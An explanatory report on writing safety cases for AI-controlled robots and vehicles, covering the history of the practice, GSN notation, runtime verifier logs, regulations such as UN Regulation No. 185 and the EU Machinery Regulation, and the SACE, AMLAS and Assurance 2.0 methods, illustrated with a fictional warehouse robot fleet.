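# Safety case reports for AI-controlled robots and vehicles, and how to generate them from verifier logs

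## Safety cases, verifiers and the logs they leave

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies in the nuclear, offshore oil, rail and defence industries have written safety cases for decades, often because a regulator will not let them operate without one. Engineers now write them for robots too.

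The argument consists of claims, which are statements that can be true or false and need support, such as "a loaded robot stops within one metre". Broad claims rest on narrower ones, and the narrowest rest on evidence, such as a test result, a calculation or a record from operation. All of them hold only for a stated operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which the developer claims the system is safe. For example, a safety case for a robot in a closed warehouse does not cover the same robot in a public car park.

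A safety case report is a dated summary of the safety case for one version of a system, though people often call the report itself the "safety case". ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence procedure, distinguishes the two. The safety case is a set of documentation that the project reviews and updates for as long as the system exists. The report summarises it at a milestone, such as the start of trials or entry into service. Under the procedure, managers can sign the report, but nobody can approve the underlying body of evidence as such. If the safety argument fails, the report's writers should identify the shortfall and conclude plainly that the system is not safe enough. They should also list any counter-evidence and what the project did about it. The report's length depends on risk. A few pages may be enough for simple equipment, but a nuclear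 licence requires far more.

### Where the practice came from

Safety cases come from the British nuclear industry. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale caught fire. The fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to an inspectorate for nuclear sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, traces the safety case to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965.

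Other industries mostly adopted the practice after accidents of their own. On 6 July 1988, explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulations should require every operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Parliament responded with regulations in 1992 that required operators to show that they had adequate systems for managing safety and had reduced, or would reduce, the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995, no installation could lawfully operate on the UK continental shelf until the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had accepted its safety case.

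It is hard to establish whether the regime made platforms safer. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported a substantial reduction in risk, for which the industry would have paid between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. But HSE was judging its own regime, and its study of risk used figures from a limited number of safety cases, not counts of accidents. Outside researchers surveyed 21 companies for the evaluation. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve gave the main credit to Cullen's report.

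A bad safety case can do harm, and the standard example is that of the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, causing a fire that killed all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the judge who led the inquiry, describes a safety case that the military had outsourced to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Very few people at the aircraft's home base knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session with 40% of the risks still open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one. Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety". He shared the view of two York academics, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that authors should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe. Software that writes reports from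 logs could produce safety cases like the Nimrod's with almost no effort, so it matters which parts of the work people give it.

### Why a checklist is not enough

The obvious alternative to a safety case is a checklist. A standard lists the features a machine must have, or the steps its makers must follow, and an inspector ticks them off. This works well when the people who write the list know in advance what makes that kind of machine safe. For example, a factory press needs a guard over its moving parts, and an inspector can see whether the guard is there.

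A learned navigation policy is a program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motion commands, using parameters set by training instead of rules written by a programmer. The robot may slow down near people in every trial without any line of code that makes it do so, so the inspector has no such line to check. An inspector can confirm that training and trials took place, but this doesn't establish what the robot will do in an aisle that looks different from the ones in the trials.

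In a safety case, the developer first states what must be true of the machine, then finds evidence for it in any suitable form. British defence procurement adopted this approach for general reasons, long before learned policies were a concern. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how the January 2005 issue of Defence Standard 00-56 moved away from mandating specific processes and instead required suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments and compelling evidence. This flexibility means that somebody competent must judge whether the argument is sound.

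### The warehouse

From here on, this report uses a fictional machine as an example. The figures illustrate a way of reasoning and don't describe any real product.

Twenty robots, steered by a learned navigation policy, move goods around a warehouse where people also work. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and the hazard considered here is a robot moving fast close to a person. The developer has set a safety requirement for it, which is a condition on the machine's behaviour meant to prevent or limit a hazard. This requirement, R1, is that once a person has been within 1.5 m of a robot for 0.5 s, the robot's speed must not exceed 0.3 m/s. The half-second gives the robot time to brake when somebody steps out from behind a shelf.

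The developer claims that the robots violate R1 in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters with a person. An encounter is an unbroken period of at least 0.5 s in which a person is within 1.5 m of a robot, so R1 applies in every encounter.

### Drawing the argument

Most safety cases run to many claims, and prose hides the connections between them. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way of drawing them. Its reference document is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The notation has six main elements:

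| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that connects a goal to the goals below it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a goal or strategy |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support |
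| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice, such as the wording of a goal |

Three nodes are enough for a first sketch of the warehouse argument:

- G1, a goal: "The robots violate R1 in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters with a person."
- C1, a context: "Definition of the warehouse operating domain."
- Sn1, a solution: "Verifier log for 4,000 operating hours."

An arrow with a solid head from G1 to Sn1 means "supported by", and one with a hollow head from G1 to C1 means "in context of". A goal must be written as a full sentence, because only a sentence can be true or false. A solution must be written as a noun phrase, because it only refers to something.

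Under the standard, whoever draws the solid arrow asserts that the evidence in Sn1 is *sufficient* to establish G1. The notation does not check this, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club says explicitly that using GSN does not make an argument true. Haddon-Cave warns that an author who begins with "the system is safe" in the top box can easily end up filling in whatever leads to that conclusion. He had seen GSN drawings several yards long and thought their complexity gave false comfort.

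A more careful author would split G1 into narrower goals, perhaps "the verdicts in the log are correct" and "the log covers every encounter", with a strategy between them and G1 to explain why the two together are enough. The standard does not allow an arrow directly from a strategy to a solution, so each narrower goal needs its own evidence. The author might also add an assumption, perhaps that people will move around the warehouse next year much as they do now. Once an argument of this form has worked, the author can replace its particulars with blanks ("The robots violate [requirement] in at most [rate] of [events]") and reuse it for another machine. Engineers call this kind of template an argument pattern.

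### What a verifier does

The evidence in Sn1 comes from a verifier, a program that checks the machine's behaviour against a safety requirement during operation. Verifiers are also commonly called runtime monitors.

"Verification" often refers to a different kind of work, which engineers do on a model of the system. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, for example, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) describe a robot's control software as state machines and translate the requirements into formal assertions. They then use model checkers and a theorem prover to check whether the assertions hold, and another tool to insert the results as evidence into the assurance case (the general term for structured arguments of this type, including safety cases). Their case studies include a mail delivery robot and an unscrewing robot that adapts when it meets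 a new type of screw. A proof of this kind can cover every behaviour of the model, but it applies to the real machine only as far as the model matches it, and a learned policy does not come in the form of a state machine. A verifier checks the real machine, including its policy, but covers only what the machine did while the verifier was running.

For R1 the verifier needs two streams of data, the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person. When the distance falls below 1.5 m, the verifier starts a timer. If the person moves away before 0.5 s have passed, it resets the timer and records nothing. Otherwise an encounter begins, and the verifier then compares every speed reading with the limit of 0.3 m/s. Each encounter ends with one verdict, the result of the check, which has three possible values.

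*Violated* means that the verifier found at least one reading above the limit while R1 applied. Nothing the robot does afterwards can change this verdict.

*Satisfied* means that the person moved away again and the robot stayed at or below the limit from the half-second mark to the end of the encounter. The verifier can therefore give this verdict only after the encounter is over and only with complete data.

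*Inconclusive* means that the data do not show whether the robot broke the limit during an encounter. For example, the sensors may have lost the person behind a pallet for two seconds, or the speed readings may have a gap, and the robot could have broken the limit during that time. An inconclusive verdict does not mean a mild violation or a probable pass.

All three concern only R1. A robot can satisfy R1 while rolling over someone's foot at 0.25 m/s. It can also violate R1 without hurting anyone, for example by passing a person at 0.35 m/s while a metre from them and moving away.

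### Evidence, but not yet an argument

The verifier log stores each verdict with the time, the robot, the software version and the readings behind it, so that a reader can interpret the verdict. Counts from the log can be used directly in a safety performance indicator (SPI). An SPI is a measurement tied to a claim, with a threshold that, if breached, counts as evidence against the claim. In the warehouse, the natural SPI is the share of encounters in which the robots violate R1, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

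Although the log is large and objective and a program can do the counting, somebody still has to explain why these entries, from these hours, bear on a claim about how the fleet behaves in general, including in encounters that have not happened yet. The explanation also has to account for encounters missing from the log and for changes to the policy. If the sensors never detected a person, the verifier never started its timer, and the log has no entry for what may have been the most dangerous encounter of the week. And if the developer retrained the policy halfway through, part of the log comes from a policy the fleet no longer uses.

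Each of these is a defeater, a stated reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning may be wrong. Good practice is to look for them. Under the Ministry of Defence procedure on ASEMS Online, projects should try to refute the evidence and arguments throughout the life of the system, and should question the whole safety case if counter-evidence undermines an argument they had accepted. Answering a defeater about missing log entries requires another claim with separate evidence, rather than more entries in the log.

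Now for the warehouse log itself. Over 4,000 operating hours, added up across the fleet, the verifier recorded 120,000 encounters:

| Verdict | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | 119,400 |
| Violated | 3 |
| Inconclusive | 597 |
| Total | 120,000 |

The claim allows 1 violation in 10,000 encounters, or 12 in 120,000. The verifier found 3, or 1 in 40,000, which is well within the limit. If all 597 inconclusive encounters also hid violations, the total would be 600, or 1 in 200, which is fifty times the limit. That is surely too pessimistic, but just ten hidden violations among the 597 would be enough to exceed the limit. Sensors may well lose track of people mostly in crowded or cluttered aisles, where a robot would probably also have the most trouble keeping to R1.

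So does this log support the claim?

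## Who requires a safety case for a robot or vehicle, and what it must contain

Whether the log is good enough depends partly on who has to be convinced. In Europe and Japan, an approval authority will probably soon have a legal duty to examine a safety case for a self-driving car. For the warehouse robots, the company may not have to convince anyone outside it, because machinery law requires the manufacturer to produce a risk assessment and a technical file, but not a safety case.

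### Road vehicles

The most detailed instructions for writing a safety case are in UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products. The US standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020. A developer who follows it writes a safety case for the whole product and has an independent assessor check it. The standard lists many topics that the developer must address, but sets no pass mark for the vehicle's driving.

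ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, gives guidance on designing, testing and arguing for the safety of automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, the system drives under certain conditions and a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, it drives without human input in designated environments. The specification has no legal force by itself, but a regulator or customer can require developers to follow it.

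Two sets of United Nations rules will give the safety case legal force. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 on automated driving systems. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU countries, Japan and the UK, recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It remains a draft until it enters into force, which will happen at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the governments object.

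GTR No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. Each country has to implement the regulation through its own rulemaking, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley.

The two texts set much the same requirements for manufacturers. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the central principle is that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer writes a safety case to show this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the GTR proposal, states that the safety case must cover the entire driving task and that the manufacturer must validate the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads.

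The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must examine it and that it must cover the system's whole life. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles' performance on the road, and that the vehicles must record and store safety-relevant data. Under Regulation No. 185, a national approval authority assesses all of this before the vehicle goes on sale.

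Authorities will have a lot of discretion, so two of them could reach different conclusions about similar safety cases. In March 2026, Japan's representative told the World Forum that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The site also lists a guidance document, dated 13 November 2026, on how to structure the safety case and provide evidence for each requirement. This guidance should narrow the differences between authorities.

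Regulators have barely begun to address learned systems. In October 2026 Japan proposed three steps for "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making: identifying the issues, discussing whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the rules. Japan is concerned that people can see little of how such a model decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident.

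The EU has binding rules for fully automated vehicles. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, an approval authority examines the vehicle's safety concept, tests the vehicle and audits the manufacturer's safety management system. The manufacturer submits documents on the hazards, the measures against them and the evidence that the measures work, which cover much of what a safety case would. The driving system must also record events such as activation, failures and collisions.

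In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is law, but much of the detail needed to authorise a vehicle is still missing. The Act provides for a Statement of Safety Principles, which so far exists only in draft. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the draft requires automated vehicles to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver and sets out ten principles for how they should visibly behave on the road. Parliament must approve the final text, and the government plans another consultation, on the wider framework, around the turn of the year.

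The draft gives manufacturers a top-level claim but does not specify what evidence would support it. techUK, a trade body, supports the choice to avoid numerical targets but wants more guidance. ITS UK, an association for transport technology, calls for objective metrics and practical evidence requirements in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). ITS UK's request seems more useful to whoever has to write the safety case, because nobody can compare a count of violations with "careful and competent" until someone has defined the phrase numerically.

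China has approved its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4 automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). The system must drive as safely as a qualified and attentive human driver would. A Level 3 vehicle must monitor whether its driver can take over, and bring itself to the safest possible state if the driver does not respond. China Daily mentions no duty to write a safety case, so a manufacturer should check the standard before assuming that a safety case written for Europe will satisfy it. A separate mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, covers data recorders for automated driving.

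The United States has no federal requirement for a safety case. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no authority approves a vehicle before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter titled "Safety Case". It is taking comments until 31 July 2027, so the final version probably won't appear soon. The binding changes NHTSA proposed in October 2026 are narrower. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes looser lighting rules and the removal of unnecessary requirements for manual controls. States can set their own conditions for testing and deployment, so a developer has to check state rules separately.

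### Robots that stay off the road

Most other robots fall under machinery law. In the EU, the main text is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, which takes the date from the official correction to the original text. The regulation covers most machines with a drive and moving parts, but excludes road vehicles, aircraft and machines built for military or police use, among others.

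The manufacturer must assess the machine's risks in a set order:

1. Determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee.
2. Identify the hazards and the situations in which they arise.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be.
4. Decide whether the risk needs reducing.
5. Eliminate the hazard, or reduce the risk with protective measures.

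If the manufacturer intends the machine's behaviour to evolve after sale, the assessment must also cover the foreseeable hazards of that evolution. The manufacturer documents the results in a technical file, together with drawings, calculations and test reports. For a machine whose safety depends on sensor data, the file should also describe, where appropriate, what the system can and cannot do and how the developer tested it.

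A technical file is not a safety case, even if it contains all the evidence a safety case would use, because the manufacturer doesn't have to argue that the evidence is sufficient or look for reasons why it might be wrong.

EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists several routes for assessing a machine, from internal production control by the manufacturer to type-examination. The manufacturer can assess most machines alone, but a few categories require an independent assessor, called a notified body. These categories include systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions.

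ISO standards fill in the technical detail. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as machines that help people move around. Both are voluntary and build on a risk assessment, and neither requires a safety case. Manufacturers have a practical reason to follow such standards, because once the EU has formally referenced a standard under the regulation, a machine that complies with it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

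### Logs the law requires

The Machinery Regulation also requires the control system to enable a log of interventions and of each version of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after the upload. The machine must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, legitimate or not.

Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy must also record data on how their safety software makes decisions. The data must remain available for one year after collection.

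Both retention periods exist "exclusively" so that the manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. One year of data may well be too little to support a claim about how often a rare failure occurs, so a developer who wants to use the data in a safety case should set a longer period.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor the systems in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Neither article will apply directly to most AI in machinery, because in July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which moved machinery to a list of products exempt from most of the Act's high-risk rules. Road vehicles were already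 on that list.

The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 12, and its rules on keeping logs, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the wording. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Unless the new requirements apply early, the Machinery Regulation's existing logging duties will be the main ones for about eighteen months after the regulation takes effect.

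The AI Act's high-risk rules, where they still apply directly, start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as certain kinds of biometrics and worker management, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Required content | Required logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Safety case, with independent assessment | Data for safety performance indicators |
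| ISO/TS 5083 | Voluntary | Guidance on design, testing and the safety case | No statutory log |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft; objection period ends in January 2027 | Safety case, safety management system, test results | Safety-relevant driving data, plus reports from service |
| GTR No. 26 | Adopted; binding only through national rules | Largely as for Regulation No. 185 | Largely as for Regulation No. 185 |
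| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Binding | Safety concept, safety management system, test results | Events such as activation, failure and collision |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Great Britain) | Act binding; Statement of Safety Principles in draft | "Careful and competent" standard; detailed evidence rules to come | Details to come |
| Chinese standard for Levels 3 and 4 | Approved; binding from 1 July 2027 | Safety equal to a qualified and attentive driver | Data recorder, under GB 44497-2024 |
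| NHTSA guidance (US) | Voluntary; update in preparation | Safety case is a possible chapter | Data monitoring is a possible chapter |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Binding; applies from 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment and technical file, no safety case | Software versions and interventions for five years; safety decisions for one year in some machines |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Binding; apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, mostly not to machinery directly | Logging capability (other articles cover documentation) | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months |
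| ISO 10218:2025 and ISO 13482 | Voluntary | Risk assessment and protective measures, no safety case | No statutory log |

### The rules for the warehouse fleet

Suppose the warehouse is in the EU and the developer supplies the twenty robots in March 2027. The rules for self-driving vehicles don't apply, because UN Regulation No. 185 covers vehicle categories M, N, L6 and L7, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These are passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers built for the road. The robots are machinery, so the developer must carry out a risk assessment and compile a technical file. The assessment would include a robot moving fast near a person as a hazard, and the speed limit in R1 as a measure against it.

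ISO 10218 mainly covers robot arms. ISO 3691-4 is a better fit for a mobile warehouse robot. It is a voluntary standard for driverless industrial trucks that also covers autonomous mobile robots. As an employer, the warehouse operator has a separate duty to assess the risks to its workers.

Whether the developer needs a notified body depends on which component performs the safety function. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety function is one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A conventional safety controller performs this function if it limits the robot's speed near people whatever the learned policy commands. If only the policy keeps the robot below 0.3 m/s, the policy performs it. A verifier that only records what happened does not perform a safety function.

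The phrase "self-evolving" is harder to interpret because the regulation's definitions don't include it. A developer could argue that a policy does not evolve if its parameters are fixed before delivery. An authority could reply that "partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" was meant to include behaviour that comes from training. The developer should ask a notified body early and record the safety decision data in the meantime, since storage costs little and nobody can recreate the data later.

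The verifier log would only partly meet these duties. It would help show which policy was running when a robot broke R1, but it would not record how the safety software reached its decisions. The developer would need a second record for those decisions and a third for software changes, though one system could store all three.

The AI Act could still apply directly if the fleet's software also assigned tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour. That function could fall under Annex III, in which case logging duties would apply from 2 December 2027.

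British machinery law, like EU law, requires a technical file but not a safety case, and the US workplace regulator has no standard specifically for robots. A cautious customer could still require a safety case in the purchase contract, perhaps using UL 4600 as a model.

The developer chose the figure of 1 violation in 10,000 encounters, which none of these rules contains. The developer therefore has to explain why a fleet that breaks R1 that often would be acceptably safe. The explanation has to start from the hazards, which the developer must list for the risk assessment anyway.

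## Building the argument from hazards to claims

A limit of 1 violation in 10,000 encounters sounds strict, but the warehouse log contains 30 encounters for every operating hour. At the permitted rate, a robot would break R1 about once in 333 hours, and with all twenty running, the fleet would break it about every 17 hours. To justify this, the developer needs an argument that runs from the ways people could get hurt, through R1, to the evidence. The developer can build it in six steps:

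1. Fix the version of the system and its operating domain.
2. Identify the hazards.
3. Derive safety requirements from the hazards.
4. State the top claim.
5. Divide the top claim until evidence can settle each part.
6. Record the assumptions and defeaters.

Few projects get through these steps in a single pass. For example, a developer who discovers that the robots can't detect a person behind a plastic curtain may go back and remove the curtained area from the operating domain.

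### From the operating domain to the requirements

The version has to include everything that affects how the robots behave near people: hardware, sensors, safety controller and policy parameters. Retraining the policy creates a new version even if the code is unchanged.

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed eight-stage method that covers the operating domain and the hazards. In each stage, the developer produces a set of documents and uses them to fill in a GSN argument pattern.

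Much of the work of defining the operating domain is deciding how much detail to include. "Walls and doors" is too coarse for a robot that relies on lidar, which measures distance with laser light and can miss a translucent door. "People" may be too coarse if children are sometimes present. But every extra detail multiplies the combinations to analyse. The warehouse developer would probably record plastic curtains, wet floors and visitors, but not the colour of the shelves.

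The developer finds hazards by examining the decisions the robot makes. Suppose a robot is driving along an aisle and a person is in its path. It can carry on, slow down, go around the person or stop. For each option, the developer considers both what is in the aisle and what the robot's software has detected. A robot that has detected the person and carries on has made a bad decision, but a robot that has not detected the person will also carry on, even if its policy works as intended. SACE treats both cases as one hazardous scenario (robot follows aisle, person in path, robot keeps its speed) and the missed detection as a possible cause.

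False detections can be hazardous too. In one of SACE's examples, a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, and the car behind could run into it. In the warehouse, a robot that stops without reason could block a fire exit.

The developer then looks for failures that the design itself could introduce, using prompt words such as "less" (the sensors detect fewer people than are present) and "intermittent". Considering "intermittent" reveals a problem with R1. If the sensors briefly lose a person every 0.4 s, the half-second timer may keep restarting. The robot might then never slow down, and a verifier that used the same sensor data would record no encounter.

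The next step is to write requirements that prevent or limit the hazards. Under SACE, these describe behaviour observable from outside the machine. R1 fits because it is written in terms of speed and distance, not brakes or the policy. SACE also recommends fixed sentence forms to avoid ambiguity. In one of these forms, R1 becomes "While a person has been within 1.5 m of a robot for at least 0.5 s, the robot shall not exceed 0.3 m/s."

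A parked robot satisfies R1. *Evolution of Formal Model-based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots* (Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi, 2019) therefore combines safety guarantees with "liveness" guarantees, which state that the robot can still reach some desired state. The paper uses a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a model of a mobile robot meets its guarantees under stated assumptions about its surroundings. Liveness matters for safety as well as productivity, because warehouse staff may be tempted to override robots that keep stopping.

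SACE also requires an argument about what happens outside the operating domain. For example, a warehouse robot might leave its domain through a door left open. The developer has to show that the robot recognises the boundary in time and then keeps the risk low. The robot could stop, but that would be dangerous in the path of a reversing lorry.

The guidance has important gaps for a fleet. It covers a single system, so the developer has to add hazards that arise when several robots interact, such as a queue that traps someone in an aisle. It also covers only the work done before deployment, and it gives example fragments but no complete safety case. Other researchers have begun to build on it. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts its principles to trains that are still at the concept stage.

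### Stating the top claim

The top claim for the warehouse is "The fleet is acceptably safe around people in this warehouse." It can't be true or false until someone defines "acceptably safe", and SACE takes that definition as an input. SACE cites a UK Law Commission consultation that offered the public three ways of comparing self-driving cars with human drivers, none of which won majority support.

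York's companion guidance for machine learning, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), lists three possible sources for a definition: an existing system to compare with, existing standards, and the views of people who know the setting. The warehouse developer could compare the robots with the forklift trucks they replaced. But *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often compare AI systems with human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. If the forklifts were dangerous, being no worse than them would be a poor standard.

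### Four ways to divide it

Dividing the argument by hazard suits a machine with a fairly short list of hazards, each with its own requirement. SACE's main argument takes this form. A reader can pick any harm and see what prevents it, so this is probably the best starting point for the warehouse. But a hazard missing from the list is also missing from the argument. One fault can also contribute to several hazards. A dirty sensor, for instance, could weaken half the branches at once, and a reader who checks one branch at a time won't notice.

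If the risk varies a lot from place to place, the developer should divide the argument by operating situation, because an average can hide a dangerous spot. Suppose all three recorded violations happened in the loading bay, which accounts for only 6,000 of the 120,000 encounters. The rate there would be 1 in 2,000, five times the limit, while the rate for the whole warehouse would still be 1 in 40,000. Dividing the argument this way requires enough evidence for each situation.

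Dividing the argument by component works well when different suppliers provide the sensors, brakes and software, since each supplier can support claims about its own part. SACE uses this approach below the level of the whole machine, where the developer allocates requirements to subsystems and then to their components. However, components that each meet their requirements can still behave dangerously together. Dividing by component also helps little with an end-to-end system, which is a single model.

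The fourth option is to divide by life-cycle stage. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from the University of Warwick and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software. They first divide the argument into three phases: requirements engineering, verification and validation, and post-deployment. They then split each phase into the steps of its development process and examine each step under six headings adapted from factory quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. For the labelling of training images, "man" might cover the labellers' competence and "measurement" the checks on their work. Developers record the results in spreadsheets, which software can turn into diagrams.

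This suits a company that updates its software often, because each team can see which claims it has to maintain. The six headings also make it harder to forget a whole category of evidence. But a team can fill in every cell of the spreadsheet and still have an unsafe vehicle, because a claim that somebody did the work properly is weaker than a claim about how the vehicle behaves. The framework, which comes with a case study on end-to-end driving, aims for a complete set of arguments. It could achieve that more easily for development activities than for hazards, because the number of hazards isn't fixed.

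Most real arguments will need more than one of these divisions. For the warehouse, it makes sense to divide by hazard first, then ask for each hazard whether the requirement is right and whether the robots meet it. If violations cluster in one place, the developer can divide that branch again by situation.

### Claims about a learned component

Requirements such as R1 are too general for the people who train a model. AMLAS is a method for translating them into requirements on the model. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, model requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

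In the guidance's running example, a car 50 m from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct position. For the model that detects them, this becomes a requirement that no box it draws around a pedestrian in an image be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. The developer must always include requirements for performance and for robustness, which is the model's ability to work when its inputs differ somewhat from the training data.

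Suppose the warehouse robots use a learned model to detect people. R1 depends on distance, so the model would need a limit on its distance error, and it would have to stay within that limit in poor light and for people who are kneeling or half hidden by a shelf. These requirements determine what data the developer has to collect. Hawkins and colleagues give the cautionary example of a medical model for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men. A warehouse dataset could easily overrepresent people who are standing up in the same way.

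A model's score can be hard to turn into a claim about the robot. One of AMLAS's example requirements is to identify people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Suppose this meant that a model missed a person in 7% of camera frames. These misses would not be independent, because a person behind a pallet in one frame is usually still behind it in the next. The model would therefore miss the same person four times in a row more often than the once in about 42,000 tries expected if misses were independent. The developer needs evidence about sequences of frames as well as the average miss rate.

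AMLAS assumes that the requirements it starts from are correct, so it can't show that R1 is adequate. It focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before deployment. A person detector fits this description. A navigation policy trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) fits less well, although AMLAS suggests that its advice on requirements and data may still help. The developer of such a policy will have to rely more on tests of the whole robot. A conventional controller that limits speed independently of the policy would also help, since AMLAS allows weaker requirements on a learned component when something else provides redundancy.

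The method takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a learned component in an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians, and counts 34 items of evidence from the process. Chen and colleagues note that the method remains largely manual and mostly covers development.

### Stricter steps and explicit doubts

In many safety cases, the lower claims make the claim above them more likely but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want developers to make each step deductive wherever possible, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be too. This usually requires an extra claim, which they call a side claim. For example, "we have dealt with each of these five hazards" implies "we have dealt with the hazards" only if there are no others, so the developer needs a side claim that the list is complete, with evidence for it.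 If there is no such evidence yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an unsupported claim that something is missing, so that nobody forgets the gap.

They are also stricter about evidence. It must be able to distinguish between the claim being true and the claim being false. One measure they describe uses two probabilities: *p*, the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *q*, the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is their difference divided by their sum:

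$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for useless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose the claim is that the warehouse verifier catches violations reliably, and the alternative is that it misses a quarter of them. The log shows three violations in 120,000 encounters, which is about equally likely either way because nobody knows how many violations there really were. The measure is therefore close to 0, and the low count is almost no evidence about whether the verifier works. Suppose the developer then stages ten violations and the verifier catches all of them. A reliable verifier would almost always do this, while one that misses a quarter of violations would do so only about 6% of the time. The measure is about 0.89, so ten staged violations are much better evidence for this claim than 4,000 hours of ordinary operation.

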